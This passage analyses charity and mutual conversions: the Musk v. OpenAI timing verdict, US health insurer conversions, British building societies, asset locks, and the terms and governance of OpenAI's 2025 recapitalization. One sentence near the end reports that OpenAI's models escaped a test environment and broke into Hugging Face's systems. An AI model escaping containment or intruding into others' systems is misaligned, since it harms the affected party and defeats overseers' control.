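None of this decided the case. A charitable trust claim must be filed within three years, so Musk needed his claims to date from August 2021 or later. He argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said removed the profit caps. OpenAI pointed to the end of his donations in 2017 and the creation of the for-profit in 2019. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to end the case early on this ground because the two sides disputed facts that a jury could settle.

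On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, so the judge could have decided otherwise, but she adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's founders had broken a charitable trust or enriched themselves unjustly. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said afterwards that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories", but the jurors had answered only the questions about timing.

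Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers suggested that the appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Appeals courts rarely overturn such findings.

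### Time limits and concealment

The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports Musk's claim that the ruling created "a precedent to loot charities". A jury's finding about when one donor should have sued doesn't bind other courts, so "precedent" is too strong. His complaint still has some force, because if insiders can hide their misuse of a charity's assets from donors until the time limit for suing has passed, they may keep what they took.

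Courts usually start the time limit for suing only when the person suing knew, or should have known, about the wrong. Musk relied on this rule when he said he had learned of the breach in 2023, but the jury rejected his account. The rule helps when a wrong is kept secret, but slow change is harder to deal with. A charity might set up a business in one year, loosen its limits on profit a few years later and give up some control after that. A donor who sues at the start may have little harm to show, but may be too late after waiting for the harm to become obvious.

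Time limits also protect people who relied on an arrangement that nobody had challenged. After 2019, investors put billions of dollars into OpenAI, and employees accepted its shares as pay. Undoing the structure years later would have taken money from many people who had no part in any promise to Musk. Savitt argued that Musk had held back his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor, the kind of delay that time limits discourage.

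Musk's position as a competitor also weakens one argument for letting donors sue. Ellerin reasoned that someone who can't gain money from a lawsuit will bring it only out of concern for the gift. Musk would have received no damages, but breaking up OpenAI's business could have been worth a great deal to xAI. A bad motive doesn't make a claim false, though, and few people without a commercial interest could afford three weeks of trial against OpenAI and Microsoft.

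OpenAI's defenders can also argue that the attorneys general of California and Delaware already represented the public. When Musk asked the court to block the company's restructuring, he argued that it lacked their approval and might never get it. The judge refused his request, as OpenAI (2026) noted in a court filing, and both attorneys general reached agreements with the company in October 2025. Those agreements are a good reason not to let every donor reopen the question, but *Holt* and *Smithers* show that an attorney general can apply the wrong test or settle for too little.

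The attorney general also has more time to sue than a donor does. California law gives that office ten years to sue over charitable property, so it could in principle bring a claim about the 2019 changes as late as 2029. But an attorney general who has already accepted OpenAI's new structure is unlikely to do so.

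## Earlier conversions of charities and mutual societies into companies

A regulator has the best chance to protect a charity's wealth when the charity wants to become a company. Consumer Reports' *Conversions 101* explains that federal law and almost all state laws permanently dedicate a nonprofit's assets to charity, so a converting nonprofit must transfer their full value to another nonprofit with a similar purpose. This requires valuing everything the charity owns. The charity's managers usually have a lot of say over the valuation, and sometimes they are also the buyers.

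Most of the evidence comes from American health care. City Limits counts 166 nonprofits that merged with or became for-profit companies over about 30 years. They were hospitals, insurers and health maintenance organizations (HMOs), which cover care from their own doctors for a flat fee. A 2001 survey found that such deals had created 139 foundations with $15.3 billion in total.

### How a conversion can enrich managers

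Suppose a charity that runs a health plan is worth $300 million and its managers want to own it. They sit on its board, which accepts a valuation of $120 million. The valuation can be this low because much of a health plan's worth lies in its brand, its contracts with doctors and its list of subscribers, which a valuer can leave out. The law then entitles the new foundation to $120 million.

The foundation gets most of its payment as a note, the company's written promise to pay it $8 million a year for 15 years without interest. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the note is worth about $61 million today. The company will pay it out of its own premiums, so the managers need little money of their own. They give the foundation $2 million for all the shares and end up owning a company worth $239 million after its debt. The foundation has received about $63 million, or a fifth of what the charity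 was worth.

If the foundation takes shares instead of a note, it gains when the company does well, and a low valuation hurts it less. But if those shares carry no votes, the foundation can't replace directors who overpay themselves or sell the company cheaply. The charity's former directors may also run the foundation, and they are unlikely to reopen a valuation they approved.

### California's health plans

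FHP, an HMO south of Los Angeles, converted in 1985, and its managers acquired it at a stated value of $38.6 million. California's attorney general argued in court that this was much too low, but the conversion went through, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Net's Plan to Shed Nonprofit Status Under Fire*.

Six years later 32 managers of Health Net, the state's second-largest HMO, offered to buy it for $108 million. They would put in $1.5 million themselves and Health Net would pay the rest over 15 years. After the plan became public, outsiders offered much more. The Los Angeles Times' *Buyout Team Resists Offers for Health Net* reported bids of $135 million from an insurer, $200 million from an investor group and $225 million from the hospital operator Humana. The managers said that their competitors would load Health Net with debt and cut jobs, services and payments to doctors.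 That may have been a reason to prefer the managers as owners, but they could still have matched the price. By November the Los Angeles Times (1991) was reporting offers of up to $300 million, while Health Net's own valuation was $127 million. Members of the buyout team dominated the board that turned the offers down.

The state approved the managers' purchase in 1992 but nearly tripled the price. Yates and David, who worked for the resulting California Wellness Foundation, say it received about $350 million at first and more than $1 billion after later mergers. Much of the growth came from the foundation's 80% stake in the new company. The managers got the other 20% for $1.5 million, and consumer advocates valued that stake at around $300 million by 1996. The managers gained this much because the state raised the purchase price without dealing with their cheap shares.

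In 1993 Blue Cross of California, a much larger insurer, moved most of its business into a new for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and kept 80% of the shares. The nonprofit still existed and controlled the business, much as OpenAI's nonprofit did after 2019, and regulators approved the move without requiring any contribution to charity. They had already stopped a stock option plan for managers, which Blue Cross dropped after talks with the state's Department of Corporations, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992).

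Community groups then pressed the department to reconsider the deal, and it decided that the deal had failed to protect the charity's assets. Blue Cross offered $100 million. The commissioner refused and hired outside consultants to value the company. According to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004), Blue Cross agreed in 1996 to give all its assets, more than $3.2 billion in cash and WellPoint shares, to two new foundations. Consumer Reports puts their grants at over $200 million a year.

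WellPoint's general counsel told Governing that the charities "were the beneficiaries of our good performance". He has a point, because some of the $3.2 billion came from growth after Blue Cross made its offer. But that growth belonged to the charity too, since it owned the shares. WellPoint's shares also traded on the stock market by then, so anyone could estimate what the 80% stake was worth.

The two foundations got very different boards. For the California Endowment, the state used a consortium of executive search firms to find directors. The California HealthCare Foundation's board consisted mostly of former Blue Cross directors, according to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, which says one of the foundation's early grants went to the HMOs' trade association. A few such grants don't show that the foundation misdirected its $2.1 billion, and it still funds care for people on low incomes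 30 years later. But by that account, a board drawn mostly from the insurer had to decide how much to give the insurer's own industry, which was an avoidable conflict of interest.

The attorney general also set a minimum for spending. The Los Angeles Business Journal reported that the Endowment, which started with $900 million, had to spend at least another $150 million over three years, or between 5% and 6% of its starting amount each year. Few promises about AI wealth specify a minimum amount to be spent.

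### CareFirst in Maryland

CareFirst was the nonprofit Blue Cross insurer for Maryland, Delaware and Washington, D.C. In 2001 its board agreed to sell it to WellPoint for $1.3 billion, which would go to foundations. The sale needed approval from Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, who refused it in March 2003 after his staff heard more than 100 hours of testimony. The report that the Maryland Insurance Administration (2003) published with his decision describes in unusual detail how managers can shape a charity's sale.

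The original deal gave CareFirst's executives about $68 million in bonuses and other payments. WellPoint acknowledged that it would otherwise have paid this money for the company, so the payments reduced the foundations' share. WellPoint's chief executive testified that his company thought the bonuses inappropriate but had to accept them to get the deal. An executive at Trigon, the rival bidder, testified that he had called them "greedy, stupid and illegal", although CareFirst's side disputed that his words were so strong. Trigon also refused to place CareFirst's chief executive, William Jews, above its own. A lawyer who had once represented Jews in contract negotiations with the board dealt with both bidders about executive pay, at CareFirst's expense and without its chairman's knowledge.

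The way CareFirst ran its sale affected the price. The board got no formal valuation before it asked for bids. Trigon raised its offer of board seats from three to five because it believed that CareFirst cared more about seats than money. Nobody asked Trigon to raise its first bid, and WellPoint, which had started lower, received guidance to match that bid. CareFirst's bank, Credit Suisse First Boston, advised that the result was fair. The bank would earn $13 million if the sale closed and about $750,000 if it didn't.

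In January 2003 the companies removed some of the payments, and WellPoint raised its price by $70 million to $1.37 billion. Blackstone, which Larsen had hired for an independent valuation, put the minimum fair price at $1.45 billion to $1.65 billion. The offer was therefore at least $80 million too low, and Larsen thought a proper auction might have brought a price above Blackstone's range.

The executives' pay was a separate reason to refuse. Maryland's 1998 conversion law barred officers from taking any of a charity's assets in a sale. After the bonuses became public in 2002, legislators added that officers could receive nothing from a sale except pay for continued work. Under the revised deal, executives who stayed for two years would collect what they would have received as severance. CareFirst's lawyers called this pay for continued work, but Larsen pointed out that the executives were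 already getting salaries, bonuses and shares for that work.

CareFirst had to prove that none of the charity's value was going to its officers, so it lost when the two sides' experts disagreed about what was reasonable. The federal excess-benefit rules often put that burden of proof on the tax authority instead.

Refusing the sale meant giving up a large endowment. Larsen's consultants estimated that a $1 billion endowment would have paid out $40 million to $47 million a year, and that $40 million could have insured about 12,000 people whom ordinary insurers would not cover. The sale also posed less danger to patients than critics feared, since Gray (2003) describes a study of Blue Cross conversions that found little sign of harm to affordability. The strongest argument against the sale was about the money. The refusal also left the people who had tried to sell the insurer in charge of it.

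Legislators responded by writing CareFirst's mission into law, replacing its Maryland directors, banning a conversion for five years and requiring pay guidelines based on similar nonprofits. The national Blue Cross association then announced that CareFirst had lost the right to use the Blue Cross name. In the settlement, described in a second report by the Maryland Insurance Administration (2003), CareFirst kept the name and the state gave up its power to approve the guidelines, though it could still forbid pay that exceeded them. In 2008, CareFirst proposed to pay its chief executive, William Jews, $18 million after dismissing him. Insurance Journal's *Maryland Chief Slashes CareFirst CEO Severance to $9 Million* (2008) reported that a later commissioner used the new powers to cut this to about $9 million.

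### States that protected less

A charity can lose the chance of a better price by agreeing to terms that favor one buyer. Colorado's Blue Cross plan borrowed money from Anthem, an Indiana insurer, on terms that entitled Anthem to half of the difference if the plan accepted a higher bid from someone else. WellPoint offered $266 million, $111 million more than Anthem, though it promised only $10 million more to the foundation. WellPoint withdrew when the plan wouldn't say whether it would enforce the loan terms. Anthem bought the plan for $155 million in 1999.

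In Georgia, lobbyists for Blue Cross persuaded legislators to allow a conversion that left nothing for charity, and it took three years and a lawsuit to win an $80 million foundation. In Connecticut, the attorney general recused himself because the insurer had helped his office in a case against tobacco companies. A special attorney general sued after the insurer's merger and recovered about $41 million.

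*The curious conversion of Empire Blue Cross* describes how New York's government took the proceeds of the conversion and used them to subsidize health care institutions and repay political obligations. That may have paid for useful care, but it gave the state a financial interest in a sale it was supposed to judge. More recently, insurers have found ways to reorganize without converting. In 2023, according to Healthcare Dive, North Carolina's legislature let the state's Blue Cross plan move assets into a parent company under the same executives, despite worries about oversight.

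### Why British savers voted to convert

Building societies are British lenders that take savings and make home loans. Their savers and borrowers are members, who own the society and have one vote each. The societies built up reserves over generations, and no member could withdraw a share of them. A 1986 law let a society become a bank if its members agreed, and the new bank could give them free shares. In effect, current members could vote to divide up the reserves that earlier members had left.

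Abbey National was the first building society to convert, in 1989, and gave each member 100 free shares. Later payments were much bigger. When Northern Rock converted in 1997, nearly 900,000 people received 500 shares each, worth £2,315 per person according to The Independent. The total was about £2.1 billion. If staying mutual had earned a saver an extra half a percentage point of interest on £1,000, it would have taken more than 460 years to earn as much. Borrowers had more reason to hesitate, because mortgages are usually larger than savings and a slightly higher rate costs more.

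None of the converted societies survives as an independent company. Barclays bought Woolwich in 2000. Halifax merged with Bank of Scotland, and Lloyds rescued the combined bank during the 2008 crisis. The government nationalized Northern Rock and took over the mortgages of Bradford & Bingley. The Spanish bank Santander acquired Bradford & Bingley's branches, as well as Abbey and Alliance & Leicester. Mutual ownership did not guarantee safety either. The Dunfermline Building Society failed in 2009, and Nationwide, the largest society, took over its healthy business. In 2024 Nationwide also bought Virgin Money, which had absorbed what remained of Northern Rock's savings and mortgage business.

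### The rule that gave windfalls to charity

The payouts attracted "carpetbaggers", people who joined a society hoping it would convert. Nationwide was receiving 25,000 applications a day when it stopped opening accounts in June 1997, The Independent reported. High minimum balances kept out speculators, but also children and ordinary savers.

Nationwide adopted a better defence that November, requiring anyone who opened an account from then on to sign over any future conversion payment to a new charity, the Nationwide Foundation. New members could still vote, but they could no longer profit from voting to convert the society. No regulator had to judge a price or a motive. Other societies copied the rule, including Cumberland Building Society, whose 1998 version was irrevocable.

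Existing members kept their rights, however, and in 1998 Nationwide only narrowly defeated a motion to convert. Prosser, in *Comeuppance for carpetbaggers*, calls the society's struggles in those years "a close-run thing". The protection grew stronger as newer members came to outnumber older ones. No building society has converted since Bradford & Bingley in 2000, though the rule is probably not the only reason, as the fate of the converted societies also made conversion less attractive. The rule also doesn't remove directors' incentive to convert, since they might expect higher pay at a bank.

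An AI developer's directors, founders and staff could similarly agree in advance to give to charity anything they gained from the removal of the company's mission lock. They could still support removing it for good reasons. Their gain would be harder to measure than a building society's payout, which was a single, visible sum, because share prices move for many reasons.

### Asset locks

The charity rule allows conversion but makes it unprofitable for the people who vote on it. An asset lock goes further by forbidding an organization from ever distributing its assets to its owners.

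Britain has offered an asset lock since 2005 through the community interest company (CIC), a type of company for social purposes that more than 30,000 organizations now use. A CIC must sell its assets at full value unless the buyer is a charity or another asset-locked body. It can become a charity but not an ordinary company. If it closes, shareholders get back what they paid for their shares, and the rest goes to another asset-locked body. A CIC with shares may normally pay private investors no more than 35% of its distributable profits as dividends. Suppose investors put £1 million into a CIC that grows to be worth £50 million and earns £5 million a year in distributable profits. They can normally receive up to £1.75 million a year in dividends, but if the company closes, they get back only their £1 million.

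The lock on assets has held better than the limit on dividends. The original rules also capped the dividend on each share, but the government loosened that cap and then abolished it in 2014 because it put off investors. Most CICs have no shareholders. The regulator describes its approach as light-touch and relies heavily on annual reports and complaints, so it could easily miss breaches of the lock such as an inflated salary or an overpriced contract with a director's firm.

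Since 1947, Italian cooperatives that want tax advantages have not been allowed to divide their reserves among members. If one closes, what is left goes to a fund that supports other cooperatives. French worker cooperatives have similar rules. Workers who leave get back only the money they put in, and the cooperative needs special permission to convert into an ordinary company. By contrast, members of the plywood cooperatives in the American Northwest could sell their shares at full value, and several of the most successful cooperatives ended up with conventional owners.

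Legislators can still weaken an asset lock. In 2016 Italy required its small cooperative banks to join larger groups, but let those with reserves above €200 million move their business into an ordinary company if they paid the state 20% of their net assets. Cambiano, a bank near Florence, chose to pay. The cooperative kept the remaining 80% under the old restrictions, so its members did not receive the reserves, but the state took a fifth of a fund that was legally designated as indivisible.

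Economists expected locked reserves to discourage investment. Suppose a cooperative can spend €1 million on a machine that will earn €150,000 a year for ten years. A worker who retires in three years will be there for only €450,000 of those earnings and can't sell a claim on the rest, and may therefore prefer higher wages now. Virginie Pérotin's *What Do We Really Know About Worker Co-operatives?* (2016) finds that the problem is smaller than the theory suggests and that worker cooperatives don't generally use less capital than similar firms. But that comparison leaves out cooperatives that were never started. Jan Podivinsky and Geoff Stewart (2007) found that in British manufacturing, people were less likely to start worker-run firms in industries that needed a lot of capital or carried more risk.

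Cooperatives also raise money in ways that can hurt their members. Italian retail cooperatives borrow heavily from their customers because they can't sell ordinary shares. When a Trieste cooperative collapsed in 2014, it owed about €100 million to some 17,000 customers.

Building AI is risky and takes a lot of capital, so a full asset lock would suit it badly. Investors buy shares in an AI developer mainly for growth, and a CIC's shareholders have no claim on the company's growing assets. A lock can instead cover only the public's part of the business, so that the company can still raise money from everyone else. American charity law does roughly this for shares that belong to a foundation. But the foundation can still lose value if it exchanges its stake for a new one at the wrong price, as the charities in California and Maryland nearly did.

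## OpenAI's move from a capped-profit company to a public benefit corporation

In October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit gave up its right to the profits above the investors' caps in exchange for about a quarter of the company's ordinary shares. It also kept the power to choose the company's directors, which OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have taken away.

### From a charity to a capped company

OpenAI's founders expected in 2015 that donations would pay for its research, but progress turned out to depend on computing power. GPT-3 needed over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general. By 2018 the board had concluded that donations could never cover the cost of the computing power OpenAI needed.

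In 2019 the nonprofit moved assets into the new capped-profit company. In return it got a capped stake, which the lawyers say matched an independent valuation of the assets, and the right to whatever remained after everyone had reached their caps. The nonprofit's board ran the company directly. Not For Private Gain notes that the company's operating agreement made the mission the directors' primary duty. OpenAI warned investors that it might never make a profit and might spend all its cash on research. It also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI.

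OpenAI's capped-profit design gave its nonprofit very strong rights. According to Verfassungsblog (2026), the design seemed to be "a masterpiece of legal engineering" but failed its first stress test in 2023.

### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit's board then had six members. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for OpenAI. Fan and Nguyen list the other three as Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever testified in the Musk trial that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. Mira Murati, then the chief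 technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and had not always told the truth.

Nobody seriously disputed the board's right to remove Altman. Investors had no board seats and no vote that could block the decision, though some looked into suing the directors. But Microsoft's job offers and the staff's threat to leave made the board take him back within five days. Sutskever, who had signed the staff's letter, left the board along with Toner and McCauley, so most of the directors who had removed Altman were on their way out as he returned (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

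Toner had reportedly told executives that even letting the company collapse could be consistent with the mission. This was a defensible reading of the directors' duty, but by then their legal control gave them little power. If the staff had left for Microsoft, the nonprofit would have controlled a company without researchers, and Microsoft would have had the researchers and a licence to most of what they had built.

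Accounts of Altman's dismissal and its reversal still conflict. Verfassungsblog attributes the dismissal to worries about integrity and safety, and the reversal to pressure from Microsoft. A law firm's review for the new board found that the directors had lost trust in Altman and that safety concerns had not caused the dismissal. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argues that the whole enterprise has clearly functioned as a for-profit since then. OpenAI's lawyers replied to similar critics that there was "zero support" for the claim that employees had acted for money. Even if the staff were right about Altman, the episode suggests that the nonprofit could not carry out a decision that the company's staff and main investor both opposed.

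In the following months, OpenAI added five independent directors, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, and set up a whistleblower hotline. Microsoft took a non-voting observer seat on the board and gave it up in July 2024.

### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that a new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares, hire its own staff and fund work in health care, education and science, but it would have no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder. In January 2025 the press put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, which was roughly 19% of the company at its last valuation or 9% at the one it was negotiating.

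OpenAI justified the change by saying that its structure put investors off. Many had declined to join recent funding rounds because they could not buy ordinary, easily understood shares. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on capital projects in 2025 and Google $75 billion, and neither was controlled by a charity.

In February 2025 Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, more than three times the reported value of its proposed stake. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover. Such rights can protect a mission but also the current managers from a buyer they dislike.

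Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review of OpenAI's restructuring plan in October 2024. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to step in, citing the nonprofit health insurers and hospitals that became for-profit in the 1990s. On 5 May OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control after all.

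OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the comparison with health conversions was mistaken because the nonprofit was not selling control and the laws in those cases applied only to health organizations. They had a point about control, but the nonprofit still needed a fair price for the claim it was giving up. The lawyers also said Musk's bid was a competitor's sham and should not be used to judge the price.

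### What the Foundation received in October 2025

The terms appear in two documents. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is a contract with the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments that Jennings obtained in return for not objecting.

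The Foundation controls the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, through a special voting share called Class N. It gives the Foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors, along with a power to remove them. While the Foundation holds Class N stock, the company also needs its written approval to:

- change the company's stated mission or its governance guidelines;
- merge, sell itself or sell a material part of its assets;
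- issue more Class N stock, or create other shares that vote on directors, apart from certain Class B shares, such as those it issues in acquisitions;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that harms the Class N holder in particular.

None of these approvals covers an ordinary share issue, an executive's pay or a contract with a firm in which a director has invested. The Foundation has to rely on the directors it appoints for those decisions. Most of these directors must be independent, and only independent directors may sit on the audit, pay and nominations committees.

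When the directors deal with safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. On everything else they balance the two, as directors of any PBC do. The stricter rule therefore covers the release of a dangerous model, but normally not the price of computing power or the size of a share award. Not For Private Gain objects that lobbying also falls outside the stricter rule. The strongest clause in the settlement therefore has almost no effect on t or p in the chain from revenue to the public.

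The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can itself require changes to a model or stop its release, even when the model meets the company's safety thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 document that sets out the committee's authority in more detail.

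The company must also give the Foundation reasonable access to its models, research and staff without charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This access could be worth a lot to a foundation that wants to use AI in medical research, and its value does not depend on the share price.

The Foundation lost its claim to govern AGI, except through its powers over safety and directors. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud services, but its licence no longer ends when OpenAI achieves AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft's separate rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods last until 2030 or until experts verify that AGI has been achieved, whichever comes first.

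### What the Foundation's board can give away

Several of these protections depend on the Foundation wanting to keep them. The memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N stock. If it did, the Foundation would also lose the power to appoint directors and the list of approvals.

| Protection | Who can end or weaken it | Notice to California |
|---|---|---|
| Sole power to appoint directors | The Foundation's board | 21 days for a change of control or of the share's rights |
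| The company's mission | The company, with the Foundation's approval | 21 days |
| The safety committee's authority | The Foundation's board | Advance notice, with no fixed period |
| Free services from the company | The company, with the Foundation's written consent | None specified |
| The memorandum itself | Only both sides together | Not applicable |

The list of events that require 21 days' notice does not mention surrender of the Class N stock, though surrender would almost certainly count as a change of control. The notice period begins only when Bonta's office has all the material facts, and the office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The office cannot block the change on its own, so if it thinks the Foundation is giving up too much, it has to go to court and argue that the directors are breaching their duty to the mission. Three weeks is a short time to prepare that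 case against directors who will say the change serves the mission.

Shareholders can also remove directors, a right that Not For Private Gain found in the company's charter and that the two attorneys general barely mention in their documents. Removal takes two-thirds of the shareholders' votes, and shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Based on ownership figures from October 2025, and assuming one vote per share, the Foundation holds 26% of the votes. If it opposed a removal, the other shareholders would need 90% of their own votes, which they could not reach without Microsoft. Shareholders could still punish a director for putting the mission first, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

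The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025) welcomes a settlement that keeps a nonprofit in control while letting the company compete. Not For Private Gain says the settlement conflicts with OpenAI's charitable mission but is a substantial improvement on the December plan. It also thinks the attorneys general may supervise OpenAI more in practice than before. Their formal authority is narrower because the nonprofit now controls less, but the Foundation's directors must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and the company's senior staff must be available every quarter.

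### What the public got for the profit caps

To value the exchange, let V be the company's value when its owners finally collect, and C the total that investors and staff could ever receive under the caps. The old right to everything above the caps was worth about V − C, or nothing if V was smaller than C. The new stake is worth 0.26V. The two are equal when

V = C / 0.74

so the old right was better only if the company ended up worth more than about 1.35 times the total of the caps. Suppose that total was $1 trillion, which is an invented figure because nobody outside knows the real one.

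| Company's final value | Old right | New 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The table leaves out the nonprofit's own small capped stake, which would add something to the old right, mostly in the first row.

The exchange leaves the public better off if OpenAI turns out to be an ordinary large company, but much worse off if it captures a big part of the world economy, which is the case the caps were meant for. If the only possible outcomes were $0.5 trillion and $5 trillion, the old right was worth more on average whenever the chance of $5 trillion was above about 5%.

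These figures assume fixed caps. If the caps rose by 20% a year, as the press reported, $1 trillion of capped claims would become $15.4 trillion after 15 years, and the company would have to be worth almost $21 trillion before the old right was worth more than the new stake. So whether the public gained or lost depends heavily on the clause governing cap increases.

The formula also leaves out the old right's weaknesses, which were the long wait for any money and the risk that investors would renegotiate the caps. The Foundation can sell ordinary shares at any time, subject to the usual restrictions. Taylor was referring to this when he said that the Foundation now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. Being able to sell seems a gain for anyone who doubted that the excess profits would ever come.

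### The warrant, dilution and the missing numbers

The Foundation's warrant is meant to restore part of what the Foundation lost in cases where OpenAI becomes very valuable. OpenAI describes the warrant as a right to buy shares at a set price. It requires the share price to rise tenfold over 15 years, which is an average of 16.6% a year. The further the price is above that threshold, the more shares the Foundation receives.

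OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers, but even a very large warrant could not have replaced the old right if the caps were fixed. Tenfold growth from $500 billion would make the company worth $5 trillion. If it were worth $10 trillion, the Foundation would own 26% of the first $5 trillion, and the warrant could at most give it everything above that, for a total of $6.3 trillion. The old right would have paid $9 trillion if the caps were fixed at $1 trillion, but nothing if they had been growing by 20% a year.

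The Foundation's latest tax filing allows a rough estimate of the warrant's size. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times, puts the Foundation's equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its rights to further shares, presumably the warrant, at another $26.8 billion. Under the standard Black–Scholes formula for pricing options, with interest at 4%, $26.8 billion would fit a warrant over roughly a tenth of the existing shares if annual volatility is 60%, or roughly a quarter if it is 40%. On either estimate, the Foundation would end up with about $3 trillion if the company were worth $10 trillion.

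Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better for the public, and that this could influence the safety committee. The added incentive is probably modest, because the directors don't receive the shares and the Foundation's 26% stake already rewards growth. It would be strongest near the end of the 15 years if the share price were just below the warrant's threshold.

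Issuing new shares will also reduce the Foundation's 26% stake. Suppose OpenAI sells $100 billion of new shares at a price that values it at $852 billion afterwards. The Foundation's stake falls to just under 23%, and at a fair price its shares are worth as much as before, but it loses some of its voting weight and part of its claim on later growth. Under the old right, new investors added to C instead, and the nonprofit lost only if the company's value failed to grow by more than their caps.

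Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyze the exchange, but the public has not seen the analysis. Maryland's insurance commissioner published Blackstone's valuation range for CareFirst before the sale could close. Bonta agreed not to object based on information from OpenAI, including its statement that the exchange was fair or reasonable to the nonprofit. His agreement was conditional on OpenAI having left out no material facts, so he could reopen the question if he learned otherwise. Outsiders would need the old caps, the warrant's size and the forecasts OpenAI gave its investors to judge the exchange for themselves.

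### The first year on two boards

The Foundation had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025. By the end of the year it had $167 billion, making it the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. It is doubtful that the Foundation became more independent of the company over the same period.

When the settlement took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI's reason was to avoid "fragmented governance", and directors who know the business may oversee it better. But they owe different duties in each role. If the company agreed to a bad contract, the Foundation's directors would have to object to a decision they had made or allowed as company directors. Not For Private Gain argues that if most of them came to put the company first, the Class N stock would mainly protect them from large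 shareholders such as Microsoft.

The settlement gave the Foundation a year to find another director who would serve only on its board. In July 2026 it added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* that they joined both the Foundation's and the company's boards. Paul Christiano became the second Foundation-only director on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, and also joined the safety committee. While at OpenAI, he helped develop the main method of training chatbots on human feedback, and he left in 2021 to found a research center on AI risk.

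Christiano was an unusual choice for a company that wants to reassure investors. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧*, quotes him as writing on social media that there is a substantial risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI, possibly very soon. He added that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He said he joined the board because he thought OpenAI could lower the risk considerably if it took on the problem.

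*OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the settlement, concludes that the company met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on the company's board as well. The report also describes the timing of Christiano's appointment as a public relations move. He was appointed after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment in July and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. But the appointment gave the Foundation a director who had publicly criticised the company's record. Outsiders can't easily tell how the safety committee uses its powers, and Kolter declined in late 2025 to say whether it had ever stopped a release.

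The critics' evidence on related-party deals is more directly about money. They point to a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the settlement, when Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held Cerebras shares. They also cite a court filing that put Altman's stakes in companies dealing with OpenAI at more than $2 billion, including about $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion. Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, is chief executive of Sierra, an AI company that is also an OpenAI business partner. These ties show that the people responsible for catching an overpriced contract often have related interests of their own, though not that OpenAI overpaid for anything. Under the settlement, the company's own board decides whether a director's outside interests compromise that director's independence.

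A committee of the US House of Representatives is investigating Altman's business dealings, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales, to examine them. California's attorney general is also investigating OpenAI. The Foundation has not publicly shown whether the prices were fair, but these inquiries may.

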